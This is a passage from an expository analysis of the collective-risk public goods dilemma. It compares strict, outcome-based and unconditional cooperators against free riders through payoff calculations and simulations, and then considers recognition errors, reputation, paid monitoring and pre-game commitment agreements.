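In the middle range, the two payoffs get closer as groups get larger. At an even split in a large population, the gap between them is (b − c + p) ÷ 2^(N−1). With the same benefit, cost and penalty, this is 1.25 in groups of four, 0.08 in groups of eight and 0.0003 in groups of 16. Strict cooperators would still be ahead in groups of 16, but by too little to affect imitation much.

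Once strict cooperators are common, they meet often enough to earn the benefit of 10, and their lead grows quickly. A lone free rider among 99 of them earns nothing, because every group she is drawn into dissolves, whereas among 99 unconditional cooperators she would earn 10. Strict cooperators can therefore drive free riders out altogether, which unconditional cooperators cannot do. Santos and colleagues confirmed the pattern for groups of seven with a threshold of four. Of the cooperative strategies they compared, the strict one was best placed to invade and take over a population of free riders, and strict cooperators then made up a large majority of that population most of the time.

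Research on repeated games also supports keeping cooperators and free riders apart. Křivan and Cressman (2020), in *Defectors’ intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game*, analysed groups whose members could leave between rounds. They argue that cooperation is highest when only homogeneous groups stay together. The veto has a similar effect before groups play, although only the cooperators refuse anyone.

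### What strictness costs

The rule that defeats free riders also prevents much successful cooperation. Suppose that 80 of the 100 players are strict cooperators. A strict cooperator accepts a group only if the other seven members are all cooperators, which happens 19 percent of the time. Yet if nobody used a veto, her group would reach the threshold of five contributors 97 percent of the time, so about 96 percent of the groups she refuses would have succeeded.

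With 80 strict cooperators, cooperators earn 1.56 on average and free riders almost nothing. If those 80 were unconditional cooperators instead, cooperators would earn 7.65 and free riders 8.48. Strict cooperators spread at the expense of free riders even though everybody is much poorer, because imitation depends on who earns more, not on total earnings.

Even a few free riders break up many groups. One free rider in a population of 100 strict players causes 8 percent of all groups to dissolve, two cause 15 percent, and five cause 35 percent. New free riders also keep appearing, because players occasionally pick a strategy at random. Strict cooperators soon replace them, but until then strict cooperators lose every group that includes a free rider.

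How much of this is waste depends on the threshold. If all eight members had to contribute, strictness would waste nothing, because any group with a free rider would fail anyway. With a threshold of five, a group can succeed with as many as three free riders, but a strict cooperator still turns it down. An outcome-based cooperator, who refuses free riders only after a failure, avoids much of this waste.

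### Adding unconditional cooperators

Real populations may also contain unconditional cooperators. Santos and colleagues give formulas for all three strategies together. A strict cooperator still needs seven cooperative companions, who can be either strict or unconditional. An unconditional cooperator earns the same from these all-cooperator groups, but she also plays in groups that contain free riders if no strict member vetoes the group.

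An unconditional cooperator earns 8 in each of these extra groups that succeeds and loses 4 in each that fails, so she does better than a strict cooperator if more than one in three succeed. In a large population, this happens when unconditional cooperators make up more than about 42 percent of the players who are not strict.

When free riders are common, cooperating unconditionally is a disadvantage. With 80 free riders, ten strict cooperators and ten unconditional cooperators, the strict cooperators earn almost exactly zero, free riders lose 0.93 on average, and unconditional cooperators lose 1.84. Unconditional cooperators do worst because they contribute to groups that nearly always fail.

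The order changes when cooperators are common. In the table, 80 of the 100 players cooperate in every row, and only the division between strict and unconditional differs:

| Strict cooperators | Unconditional cooperators | Payoff of a strict cooperator | Payoff of an unconditional cooperator | Payoff of a free rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 1.56 | – | almost 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 1.56 | 1.69 | 0.12 |
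| 20 | 60 | 1.56 | 2.78 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 70 | 1.56 | 4.44 | 3.72 |
| 0 | 80 | – | 7.65 | 8.48 |

Strict cooperators earn 1.56 regardless of how the others divide, but everyone else earns more as the number of strict cooperators falls. Free riders earn more because they now find groups that accept them and succeed. They overtake the strict cooperators when 61 of the 80 cooperators are unconditional. Strict cooperators still avoid free riders as well as before, but their refusals now do little to reduce free riders' earnings because others accept them.

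Unconditional cooperators earn more than strict ones in each of the three mixed rows, so imitation replaces strict cooperators with unconditional ones, slowly at first. If free riders have disappeared, both kinds of cooperator earn 8, and only chance changes their numbers. If there is one free rider alongside 50 strict and 49 unconditional cooperators, the unconditional cooperators earn less than 0.01 more than the strict ones, because when they are grouped with the free rider, a strict member nearly always vetoes the group. As strict cooperators become rarer, more of these groups go ahead, and the unconditional cooperators' advantage grows.

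Even a few strict cooperators protect the unconditional cooperators, who benefit without contributing to that protection. In a population of 100 with one free rider, four strict cooperators are enough to keep the free rider's payoff below that of the unconditional cooperators. With 20 free riders and 80 cooperators, five strict ones are enough, but they earn 1.56 each, while the unconditional cooperators earn about 5.8. The problem resembles the second-order free riding that weakens punishment, except that strict cooperators miss out on successful games instead of paying to fine free riders.

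These payoffs suggest that in a population that begins with free riders, strict cooperators would spread first, because they avoid the penalties. Once they have made free riders scarce, unconditional cooperators can enter and gradually replace the strict cooperators. When only three or four strict cooperators remain, free riding becomes advantageous again, and the population moves towards the stable mixture of unconditional cooperators and free riders described earlier. A strict cooperator who appeared in that mixture would earn about 1.1, while the others earned about 7.2, so her strategy would not return unless a run of errors made cooperation collapse.

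Strictness would then have been useful even though it did not last. Strict cooperators can spread without first passing the tipping point that unconditional cooperators must pass. They leave behind a population in which most groups succeed, although free riders remain.

In some other models, choosy and undemanding cooperators coexist. These models concern indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with a reputation for helping others. *Indirect reciprocity, image scoring, and moral hazard* (Brandt and Sigmund, 2005) showed mathematically that a stable mixture of discriminating and undiscriminating altruists can resist defectors if each individual's social network evolves over time. In the simulations of *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, some individuals accepted a random partner and others preferred partners with a good reputation. Each type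 ended up at about half of the population. Cooperation averaged 88 percent, with occasional invasions by defectors. It rose as choosy cooperative strategies spread, but not as undemanding cooperative strategies did.

Being choosy is probably less of a disadvantage in those simulations than in the collective-risk dilemma. In the simulations, someone who prefers a partner with a good reputation can pass over one person and help another. In the dilemma, a strict cooperator has to find seven acceptable companions at once, and if one is a free rider, she loses the chance to cooperate with the other six.

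## Refusing free riders only after a failure

An outcome-based cooperator turns down fewer promising groups than a strict one does. She always contributes, and she joins any group unless her last one failed, in which case she declines every group that contains a known free rider, as a strict cooperator would. Santos and colleagues devised the strategy after an experiment in which people preferred a cooperative robot to a free-riding one only if they had just lost.

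A player who refuses free riders only after a failure uses her last result as a rough guide to the population. Groups often fail where free riders are common, so she tends to refuse them when doing so helps her. Failures are rare where cooperators are common, and refusing free riders there would mostly make her miss games that would have succeeded. She can adjust without knowing how many free riders there are, although she still has to recognise those she meets.

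### How the model treats memory

Following every player's history would be complicated, so Santos and colleagues replace the histories with an average. They first calculate u, the chance that an outcome-based cooperator's last group failed. She contributes herself, so her group fails if fewer than M − 1 of the others contribute. In a population of Z players, with l outcome-based cooperators, d free riders and nobody else,

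u = sum, for i from 0 to M − 2, of C(l − 1, i) × C(d, N − 1 − i) ÷ C(Z − 1, N − 1).

Each term is the chance that exactly i of her N − 1 companions cooperate. If there are also strict cooperators, the sum leaves out groups that contain them, because those groups either dissolve or succeed.

The model then treats a share u of the outcome-based cooperators as strict and the rest as unconditional. With these numbers, the formulas for strict and unconditional cooperators give the payoff of each kind, and an outcome-based cooperator earns the weighted average:

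u × (payoff of a strict cooperator) + (1 − u) × (payoff of an unconditional cooperator).

An outcome-based cooperator's payoff is an average of what a strict and an unconditional cooperator would earn in the same population, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. Her advantage is that her payoff is usually close to the higher one. When free riders are common, u is near 1 and she avoids the losses of an unconditional cooperator. When they are rare, u is near 0 and she joins nearly all the groups that a strict cooperator would refuse.

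### Eighty cooperators and twenty free riders

In the running example, groups have eight members and a threshold of five, and the population has 80 outcome-based cooperators and 20 free riders. An outcome-based cooperator's group fails if at most three of her seven companions cooperate, so u is about 2.9 percent. On average, 2.3 of the 80 refuse free riders at any given time, and the other 77.7 accept everyone.

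An outcome-based cooperator earns 1.56 while she is refusing, the same as a strict cooperator always earns in this population. She earns 6.72 while she accepts everyone. Her average is therefore 0.029 × 1.56 + 0.971 × 6.72, or about 6.57, more than four times what a strict cooperator earns.

The difference comes from the groups that go ahead. About 81 percent of groups now succeed, 14 percent dissolve, and the rest fail. If all 80 cooperators were strict, only 16 percent would succeed and nearly all the others would dissolve.

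Free riders do well too. They earn 7.06, slightly more than the outcome-based cooperators, so imitation increases their number. Other mixtures give different results:

| Outcome-based cooperators | Chance that her last group failed | Payoff of an outcome-based cooperator | Payoff of a free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | −0.02 | −0.41 |
| 50 | 51% | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| 70 | 12% | 3.16 | 2.72 |
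| 80 | 3% | 6.57 | 7.06 |
| 90 | 0.2% | 7.93 | 9.71 |

Outcome-based cooperators earn more than free riders until there are about 76 of them, and less above that number, so the two settle into a stable mixture of roughly 76 to 24. Unconditional cooperators reach a similar share only if they first pass a tipping point, which outcome-based cooperators don't have. A lone outcome-based cooperator among 99 free riders has almost always experienced a failure, so she refuses to play and does about as well as a lone strict cooperator would. The strategy can therefore spread from a single individual, although its earnings advantage over free riding shrinks to about 0.07 when there are 45 outcome-based cooperators.

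### What it means to outcompete free riders

Outcome-based cooperators outcompete free riders in that they make up a larger share of the population over a long run, but they do not eliminate them. Outcome-based cooperators who have just succeeded will all accept a lone free rider, whom strict cooperators would shut out.

Some free riding can even save a group money. A group of eight needs only five contributions. If all eight members contribute, they earn a total of 64, but if exactly five do, they earn 70, because the same benefit costs 6 less. Santos and colleagues see this as an advantage of the mixture over full cooperation, since groups can succeed without everyone contributing.

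In the running example, however, imitation spreads free riding beyond the level that benefits the population. With 90 outcome-based cooperators and ten free riders, the average payoff is about 8.1, slightly more than the 8 that everyone would earn if all contributed. But the free riders earn 1.8 more than the cooperators, so they spread. At the stable mixture, the average has fallen to about 5.4, about two thirds of the groups succeed, and a quarter dissolve. A population of strict cooperators with almost no free riders left averages close to 8, and even the stable mixture of unconditional cooperators and free riders averages about 7.2. Compared with full cooperation, the outcome-based mixture loses more in benefits than it saves in contributions.

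### Replacing strict cooperators

Strict cooperators are better at removing free riders than outcome-based cooperators are, but they can decline when the two compete. The more tolerant player joins more groups and benefits if enough of the extra ones succeed. Unconditional cooperators can replace strict cooperators for the same reason.

Since each success brings her b − c and each failure takes c + p from her, the share that succeeds must be greater than

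(c + p) ÷ (b + p).

With the usual payoffs, this is the one third found earlier.

Unconditional cooperators depend on a few strict cooperators to keep free riders' earnings down, but outcome-based cooperators can do this themselves after the strict ones have gone. If free riders multiply, more groups fail, and more outcome-based cooperators begin to refuse free riders.

Santos and colleagues let free riders, strict cooperators and outcome-based cooperators compete in groups of seven with a cost of 2. The population spent most of its time in states where outcome-based cooperators were very common, and this was clearer with a threshold of six than with four. Their later calculations for groups of eight gave the same result for these two thresholds.

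### The effect of the threshold

At the lowest threshold, M = 1, outcome-based cooperation is the same as unconditional cooperation. An outcome-based cooperator's own contribution is enough for her group to reach the threshold, so she never experiences a failure and never refuses anyone.

Free riders prevailed in the three-way contest with strict and outcome-based cooperators when the threshold was low, but most groups can still succeed there with few cooperators. With M = 1 and the usual payoffs, a stable mixture of unconditional cooperators and free riders contains only about 23 percent cooperators, yet about 87 percent of groups succeed because one contributor is enough. Cooperators are scarce mainly because few are needed. Refusing free riders would make little sense in such a population, since nearly every group contains several and most groups succeed anyway.

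A higher threshold generally favours outcome-based cooperators. A successful group can include fewer free riders, so free riding leads to failure sooner, and these cooperators respond to failure by refusing free riders.

The trend ends where every member has to contribute. In groups of seven with a threshold of seven, strict cooperators were slightly more common than outcome-based ones. A strict cooperator loses nothing by refusing a group with a free rider, because that group is certain to fail. An outcome-based cooperator who has just succeeded will join it, losing her contribution and incurring the penalty. The strict cooperators' lead was small, presumably because both types behave alike when free riders are common and seldom meet one when free riders are rare.

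### The effect of the cost

Santos and colleagues found that a low cost of contributing favours outcome-based cooperators over strict ones, while a high cost favours them over unconditional ones. The share of extra groups that must succeed, (c + p) ÷ (b + p), explains both results. With the benefit at 10 and the penalty at 2, the share changes as follows:

| Cost of contributing | Share of the extra groups that must succeed |
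|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 8 | 83% |

If contributing costs 1, joining a group with free riders is a good bet even if the group fails more often than it succeeds, but strict cooperators always refuse. If contributing costs 8, joining is a much worse bet, because the gain from a success is only 2 and the loss from a failure is 10. Unconditional cooperators keep joining however often these groups fail, while outcome-based cooperators stop after one failure.

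When contributing is costly, outcome-based cooperators may be needed for any cooperation at all. Suppose that contributing costs 5 and that groups of eight need six contributors. If the population has only free riders and a share x of unconditional cooperators, the expected gain from being pivotal is 12 × 21 × x⁵(1 − x)², which never exceeds about 3.8. Since this is less than the cost, the unconditional cooperators would dwindle whatever their starting share.

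### The cycle with unconditional cooperators

Santos and colleagues let outcome-based cooperators, unconditional cooperators and free riders compete in this game, and the population moved in a cycle. The payoffs in four populations of 100, calculated from their formulas, show what drives it:

| Free riders | Outcome-based | Unconditional | Payoff of a free rider | Payoff of an outcome-based cooperator | Payoff of an unconditional cooperator |
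|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 10 | −0.93 | −0.01 | −3.25 |
| 25 | 65 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 25 | 10 | 65 | 2.76 | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | −0.86 | −0.58 | −2.86 |

When free riders dominate, almost every group fails. Unconditional cooperators contribute 5 to these groups and suffer the penalty as well, whereas outcome-based cooperators refuse to play. The outcome-based cooperators earn the most, so they spread.

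By the second row, outcome-based cooperators have cut the free riders to 25. Enough groups now succeed that unconditional cooperators do slightly better, because some outcome-based cooperators still refuse groups after a failure. The difference is only 0.03, so chance strongly affects how quickly one kind replaces the other. It would shrink further if free riders became rarer, since outcome-based cooperators would then accept nearly every group too.

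In the third row, unconditional cooperators have largely taken over. There are as many free riders as before, but few people are left to refuse them. The free riders' payoff rises from 0.60 to 2.76, well above that of either kind of cooperator, and they begin to multiply.

As they do, groups start to fail again. With 50 free riders, unconditional cooperators lose 2.86 on average, while the remaining outcome-based cooperators, who now refuse most groups, lose only 0.58. This is less than the free riders lose, so outcome-based cooperators spread again.

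Strict cooperators could not easily recover this way in the earlier example with a cost of 2, because the population settled into a mixture in which most groups succeeded. At the higher cost, no such mixture is possible. Once outcome-based cooperators are rare, free riders keep spreading until refusing them is advantageous again.

García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, describe a similar cycle in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with three strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Without defectors, tit-for-tat and constant cooperation earn the same. Constant cooperators can therefore become common by chance, which lets defectors spread, and cooperation returns only when tit-for-tat invades again. In the collective-risk dilemma, outcome-based and unconditional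 cooperators also earn the same if there are no free riders. But as long as a few free riders remain, unconditional cooperators have a small advantage, so their rise doesn't depend on chance alone.

### Real histories instead of an average

Outcome-based cooperators would refuse more often if the model tracked what happens to each of them. The formula for u is based on how many of the groups a player would be drawn into would fail. It doesn't account for groups that never play because another outcome-based cooperator vetoes them. It also assumes that a player who refuses a group starts afresh with the next one. If she instead goes by the last group that actually played, she stays strict, accepting only groups without a free rider, until she has played in a successful one.

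With 80 outcome-based cooperators and 20 free riders, a cooperator finds seven cooperative companions only 19 percent of the time, so one failure makes her strict for about five draws on average. Allowing for this, and for the groups that others veto, about eight of the 80 would be refusing at any time, instead of 2.3. They would break up more groups, and everyone would earn less, but free riders would lose more than cooperators. Outcome-based cooperators would then earn more than free riders instead of less, at about 4.6 against 4.4. The stable mixture would lie between 80 and 85 cooperators instead of at 76.

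The effect is stronger when free riders are more common. In an evenly split population, an outcome-based cooperator who has failed would need an average of about 170 draws to find seven cooperative companions. Around 80 percent of outcome-based cooperators would be refusing at any time, compared with 51 percent in the formula. Real histories thus make outcome-based cooperators more like strict ones, so they are better protected from free riders but more groups never play. The strategy may also be less attractive to people who cannot wait that long.

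### Remembering more than one game

A single result is weak evidence about the population. With 80 cooperators and 20 free riders, groups fail mostly through bad luck. A player who has just been in a failed group will then refuse groups with free riders, although most of those groups would succeed. If she waited for two failures in a row, she would rarely make this mistake, but where free riders really were common, she would lose another 4 before refusing. Whether she should wait depends on how quickly the population changes and how much she loses when a group fails.

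Limits on memory can also make a strategy look stronger than it is. LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity*, warn that a strategy that wins among players with restricted memories may lose once more complex strategies can enter. They also describe conditions that remove this danger. Suppose two players repeat a game, and one bases her moves on certain information about the past, which she can update after each round without recalling older rounds. The other player then has a best reply that uses only the same kind of information, so he would gain nothing from a longer memory.

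An outcome-based cooperator's memory can be updated in this way, since the result of each new game replaces the last one. But the theorem concerns two players who meet repeatedly, whereas outcome-based cooperators are in a new group of eight for each game, within a population whose make-up changes, so it does not rule out a better strategy with a longer memory in the collective-risk dilemma.

### Groups that do not form at random

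In the model, a player who refuses a group cannot influence whom she meets next, but real people often look for better partners after a bad experience. *Risk-driven migration and the collective-risk social dilemma* (2012) placed players on a grid and had them move in response to the risk of failure. A cluster of free riders broke up because their groups kept failing, and only the free riders near cooperators remained successful. Cooperators could first become successful at the edge of a mixed area, where there were no free riders around them. Failure therefore changed whom players interacted with, as it does for outcome-based cooperators, but no one had to veto a group.

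Players can also choose partners before a failure. In *Partner selections in public goods games with constant group size* (2009), players chose group members from among their neighbours by reputation. Free riders were excluded, cooperators met each other more often, and groups with many cooperators became harder for free riders to invade. Payoffs in that game rose with each contribution, so the result may not fully apply to a game with a threshold.

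If cooperators can find each other like this, they lose less by being strict and have less reason to tolerate free riders. Outcome-based cooperation is therefore most useful where people have some control over whether they play but little over whom they meet.

### Strategies left out

Each contest includes only three strategies, two of which cooperate. This may favour cooperation, since a player who tries a strategy at random is twice as likely to pick a cooperative one as to pick free riding. García and Traulsen raise the same objection to the contest between tit-for-tat, constant cooperation and constant defection. When they added the other strategies that respond to an opponent's last move, cooperation still evolved, but at a noticeably lower level. They recommend checking small models against a larger set that includes every strategy of the same complexity.

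A larger set of strategies can also make cooperation more likely. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) took a model in which players can send each other costless messages and expanded it from four hand-picked strategies to all eight that its rules allow. Cooperation became more robust because the added strategies gave it new ways to spread. It is therefore hard to predict whether a small set of strategies will overstate or understate cooperation.

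The contests in the collective-risk dilemma leave out several plausible kinds of player. One is a free rider who accepts only cooperators as partners. Another responds to the risk by changing how much she contributes rather than whom she joins. *Evolution of conditional cooperation in collective-risk social dilemma with repeated group interactions* (2023) modelled players who start as free riders and decide whether to contribute in later rounds, depending on the risk and on how many others contributed early on. When the risk was high enough, switching to contributing in time helped keep cooperation high. Such players might compete with outcome-based cooperators because they can rescue a group that is about to fail, while an outcome-based cooperator can only avoid the next failing group.

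Santos and colleagues later simulated all eight possible strategies, which differ in whether a player contributes, whether they accept free riders after a success, and whether they accept them after a failure. Outcome-based cooperators remained among the most common types as long as players could recognise free riders often enough.

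## When free riders are hard to recognise

Selective cooperators can refuse only the free riders they recognise. In the main model of Santos and colleagues, they recognise every free rider, but the simulation with all eight strategies drops this assumption. Instead, each other member of a prospective group recognises a free rider with probability q, the identification probability. Cooperation survived at surprisingly low values of q, partly because players detected free riders independently of each other.

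### The simulation with eight strategies

Three yes-or-no choices define a strategy:

| Contributes? | Accepts known free riders after a success? | Accepts them after a failure? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Unconditional cooperator |
| Yes | Yes | No | Outcome-based cooperator |
| Yes | No | No | Strict cooperator |
| Yes | No | Yes | Cooperator who refuses only after a success |
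| No | Yes | Yes | Ordinary free rider |
| No | Yes | No | Free rider who refuses only after a failure |
| No | No | No | Free rider who always refuses other free riders |
| No | No | Yes | Free rider who refuses only after a success |

Every type accepts a group in which she has recognised no free rider. As before, a single refusal dissolves the group.

The population had 100 players in groups of seven with a threshold of six, so a group could succeed with at most one free rider. The benefit was 10, the penalty was 2, and Santos and colleagues tried two costs of contributing. Players started with random strategies and then imitated each other as in the main model. Before each comparison, the program drew 500 groups for each of the two players and averaged each player's payoffs. A run lasted 25,000 generations of 100 revisions each, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

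When q was close to zero, free riders prevailed. As q rose, cooperation and the share of successful groups rose too, mostly because unconditional and outcome-based cooperators became more common. Santos and colleagues report that cooperation could emerge and last once q exceeded about 0.1. The threshold was higher when contributions cost more.

The published pseudocode has a gap that weakens the simulation's evidence about outcome-based cooperators. Each player carries a record of whether her last game succeeded. The pseudocode sets this record to "success" at the start and after every successful game, but no line changes it after a failure. If the simulation ran exactly as printed, outcome-based cooperators would never refuse anyone and would behave just like unconditional ones. The line is probably missing only from the printed version, since the text describes the record as showing wins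 and losses. But outcome-based and unconditional cooperators ended up almost equally common, which would also happen if the line were missing from the simulation itself. The simulation is therefore better evidence that cooperation benefits from refusing free riders than that it benefits from refusing them only after a failure.

### Why the players who never refuse come out ahead

Unconditional cooperators ended up slightly more common than outcome-based ones. But cooperation disappeared when Santos and colleagues ran the simulation with only unconditional cooperators and free riders.

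Cooperation has trouble starting when no one refuses free riders. If contributing costs 2, unconditional cooperators in groups of seven with a threshold of six can spread only once they make up about 58 percent of the population. Random starting strategies give them about half, which is too few. If contributing costs 5, their share falls wherever it starts, because the expected gain from being pivotal never exceeds about 4.8. Players who refuse free riders can spread from much smaller numbers.

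As in the smaller contests, unconditional cooperators take a small lead once free riders are scarce. They owe this lead to less common players, so a strategy's frequency is a poor guide to how much cooperation depends on it.

When q is zero, nobody ever recognises a free rider, so nobody refuses one. All four kinds of cooperator then behave alike, which has the same effect as removing the selective strategies.

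### Many chances to catch a free rider

Under the acceptance rule of the simulation, each member separately has a chance q of recognising each free rider in the group. Suppose that six strict cooperators meet one free rider. The group plays only if all six fail to recognise her, which has a probability of

(1 − q)⁶.

A single free rider among six strict cooperators goes unrecognised 53 percent of the time when q is 0.1 and 12 percent of the time when q is 0.3. With two free riders among five strict cooperators, both go unrecognised only 35 percent and 3 percent of the time, because there are ten chances to recognise one of them.

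The same formula applies to a lone strict cooperator among free riders. All six of her companions are free riders, and she joins them only if she fails to recognise every one. The table shows how both kinds of newcomer do when contributing costs 2:

| q | Chance that the group plays | Payoff of a lone strict cooperator among free riders | Payoff of a lone free rider among strict cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
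| 0 | 100% | −4.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.05 | 74% | −2.94 | 7.35 |
| 0.1 | 53% | −2.13 | 5.31 |
| 0.2 | 26% | −1.05 | 2.62 |
| 0.3 | 12% | −0.47 | 1.18 |

The free riders around the lone strict cooperator earn about −2, so she does better than they do if

(1 − q)^(N−1) < p ÷ (c + p).

With a cost of 2, q has to be above about 0.11, and with a cost of 5 it has to be above about 0.19, because joining a bad group by mistake then leads to a larger loss. The same thresholds apply to an outcome-based cooperator who has just failed. This may be why cooperation appeared at a q of roughly 0.1 in the simulation, and why a higher cost required a higher q.

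Protecting existing cooperation takes less information. The strict cooperators around the lone free rider earn about 8, so she does worse than they do once q exceeds about 0.04.

Strict cooperators can earn more when they recognise free riders less often. In a population of 90 strict cooperators and ten free riders, strict cooperators earn an average of 4.15 under the acceptance rule if they recognise everyone, and 5.57 if q is 0.1. When six strict cooperators overlook one free rider, the group goes ahead and succeeds. Free riders gain from this too, but they still earn only 2.65.

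These figures assume that every cooperator in a group is watching for free riders to refuse, but outcome-based cooperators don't do this when they have just succeeded. If only two of six cooperators are watching, both miss a lone free rider 81 percent of the time when q is 0.1, and 49 percent of the time when q is 0.3.

### When everyone relies on the same source

The chances multiply only if the members' mistakes are independent. Suppose all six strict cooperators consult the same list of known free riders. If a free rider isn't on the list, nobody recognises her. When q is 0.1, a free rider gets into 90 percent of groups and earns about 9, more than the strict cooperators' 8. To keep her out, the list has to include more than 20 percent of free riders, whereas members who find out independently each need to recognise only about 4 percent.

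A lone strict cooperator among free riders can still do well with such a list, because it protects her unless it misses all six of her companions. She loses this protection if one fault hides all of them, for example if they have all learned to pass the same test. She then needs a q above 0.5, instead of 0.11, to earn more than the free riders.

In the simulation, nobody mistakes a cooperator for a free rider, so it leaves out a drawback of independent judgement. Seven strict cooperators make 42 judgements about each other, and one false accusation dissolves the group. If each judgement has a 1 percent chance of being a false accusation, about a third of these groups dissolve, and at 5 percent almost nine in ten do. If the groups instead used a shared list of free riders that wrongly included 1 percent of cooperators, only about 7 percent would dissolve.

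Requiring two members to recognise the same free rider would reduce the damage from false accusations. At a false accusation rate of 1 percent, only about 1 percent of groups of seven cooperators would dissolve. When q is 0.3, six strict cooperators would still stop a lone free rider 58 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent if one accuser is enough. But a strict cooperator surrounded by free riders could no longer stop the game by herself. Unless she could also stay out alone, she would lose the advantage that lets her strategy spread when it is rare.

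### Reputation

People often identify free riders by reputation. Santos and colleagues cite a model by Ghang and Nowak in which pairs play only if both agree, and cooperators turn down anyone with a reputation for defecting. Cooperation evolved as long as players took part in enough rounds on average. With too few rounds, a reputation has little time to form or affect later games.

The strict cooperator's rule also appears in research on reputation in groups. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that the simple principle "all good, help; one bad, halt" can sustain cooperation in groups. Wrongly giving someone a bad reputation affects the stability of cooperation in much the same way as someone free riding by accident. Mistakenly giving a good reputation, by contrast, raises the general level of reputations but makes free riders harder to pick out.

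False accusations can also be self-reinforcing. If good reputations become too rare, players with bad ones struggle to recover, because they are seldom in a group where everyone is in good standing and cooperation can resume. In the study, good reputations collapse beyond a tipping point. Mistakes in people's favour can then help, because a few undeserved good reputations give others someone to cooperate with and a way to restore their own standing.

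People may also disagree about who is a free rider, but many models assume that everyone agrees about everyone else's reputation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) makes this assumption and calls it a strong idealisation, although it can serve as a useful reference point. When people form their own opinions, one mistake can lead to others. Suppose that under the local norm, helping a free rider makes a person bad, and one observer wrongly believes that Anna is a free rider. When Ben helps Anna, this observer lowers her opinion of him, while everyone else thinks well of him. According to *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025), strict norms of this kind fail to sustain cooperation once people disagree.

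Disagreement is especially troublesome for a group that needs everyone's consent. Seven people with different opinions may catch more free riders than seven who agree, but one member's mistaken grudge is enough to block the group. A refusal may then start further disputes, because anyone who thinks all the members are in good standing will see the person who refuses as unwilling to contribute.

### Paying someone to watch

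Players can also pay for information. In the model of *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions*, groups play a public goods game for several rounds, and excluders pay a fixed fee to monitor everybody. In a particular round, they expel the free riders they have identified and pay a further fee for each. Free riders keep what they gained in earlier rounds.

Excluders may gain nothing if they expel free riders too late. In one example, groups of five play ten rounds on average, each contribution of 1 triples in value, monitoring costs 0.1 for the whole game and each expulsion costs 0.4. By the model's payoff formula, a lone excluder among four free riders gains 18.3 over the game if she expels them in the first round, 1.5 in the eighth and −0.9 in the ninth. Free riders in groups without an excluder earn nothing, so excluders can begin to spread only if they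 act by the eighth round.

Even when exclusion comes early, plain cooperators, who don't pay the monitoring fee, replace the excluders once free riders are gone. Free riders then return, and excluders become useful again. Selective players may therefore lack the information they need when free riders begin to return, because nobody has been paying for monitoring. In a finite population with random changes of strategy, early exclusion still kept cooperators dominant most of the time.

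*Bonus-based mercenary punishment promotes cooperation in public goods games* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies hired players whose only role is to watch for free riders and punish them. Cooperators pay these players a bonus, and the fines subsidise other players. A suitable bonus sustained the punishers and reduced the advantage of free riding. Cooperators could still become second-order free riders by leaving others to pay the bonus.

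If groups used this arrangement to choose partners and all relied on one hired monitor, they would also share the monitor's mistakes, and a free rider who fooled or bribed that person would get into every group.

### Promises before the game

A group can ask players to commit to contributing instead of trying to work out who is likely to free ride. *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2017) models players who propose an agreement before a public goods game and pay a fee to arrange it. The game goes ahead if at least F members of the group commit to contributing; otherwise, the proposers refuse to play and everyone gets nothing. Anyone who commits and then free rides has to pay compensation.

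International treaties often set such participation thresholds. Han and colleagues cite the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which needed ratification by at least 55 parties to enter into force. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed 11 ratifications, and a convention protecting the north-east Atlantic needed ratification by every country that had negotiated it.

Ordinary free riders decline the offer to commit and hope that the group plays anyway. Fake committers promise to contribute but don't. A third type of free rider never pays to arrange an agreement, but contributes if someone else arranges one and free rides otherwise.

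Han and colleagues worked out when proposers hold their own against each type, in the sense that a single proposer is more likely to take over a population of the other type than the reverse. The fee must be low enough for proposers to withstand those who leave the arranging to others. The compensation must be high enough to deal with fake committers. Against ordinary free riders, proposers must insist on enough participants. If groups are large compared with the growth of the contributions, F has to be higher, and even with a very small fee it must exceed

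N + 1 − r,

where r is the factor by which contributions grow. In groups of five, at least three members have to commit if contributions quadruple, and at least four if they grow by a factor of 2.5. A higher fee also calls for a higher F.

In one example with groups of five and contributions that quadruple, fake committers and those who left the arranging to others almost disappeared, but the population still consisted of ordinary free riders about 16 percent of the time. Once the compensation was high enough to make broken promises unprofitable, raising it further achieved little more, because a larger amount affects only people who would have kept their word anyway.

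Two experiments that Han and colleagues discuss are consistent with this. In Chen and Komorita's experiment, people contributed a lot when agreements were binding, but free riding was widespread when they were not. In Cherry and McEvoy's, participants who committed paid a deposit and got it back only if they contributed. Contributions were substantial when the deposit was large enough. Nobody paid to arrange the agreement in either experiment, so the results don't show whether people would pay the fee that matters so much in the model.

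When an agreement covers several rounds, a proposer who discovers broken promises can claim compensation and end the game, or carry on with those who contribute. In one case, she needed four of the five members to commit at the start. She could then accept fewer than four actual contributors if the agreement lasted less than about ten rounds, but she again needed four if it lasted more than about 40. Tolerating fake committers in a long agreement lets them exploit the group many times, whereas claiming compensation limits them to one round.

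People who never commit are harder to deal with. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2015), in *Avoiding or restricting defectors in public goods games?*, found that agreements with compensation produced substantial cooperation but could not keep free riders out entirely. They compared proposers who refuse to play unless everyone commits with proposers who pay to restrict what non-committers can get from the public good. Restriction led to more cooperation, especially in larger groups, but it requires a benefit that is at least partly excludable.

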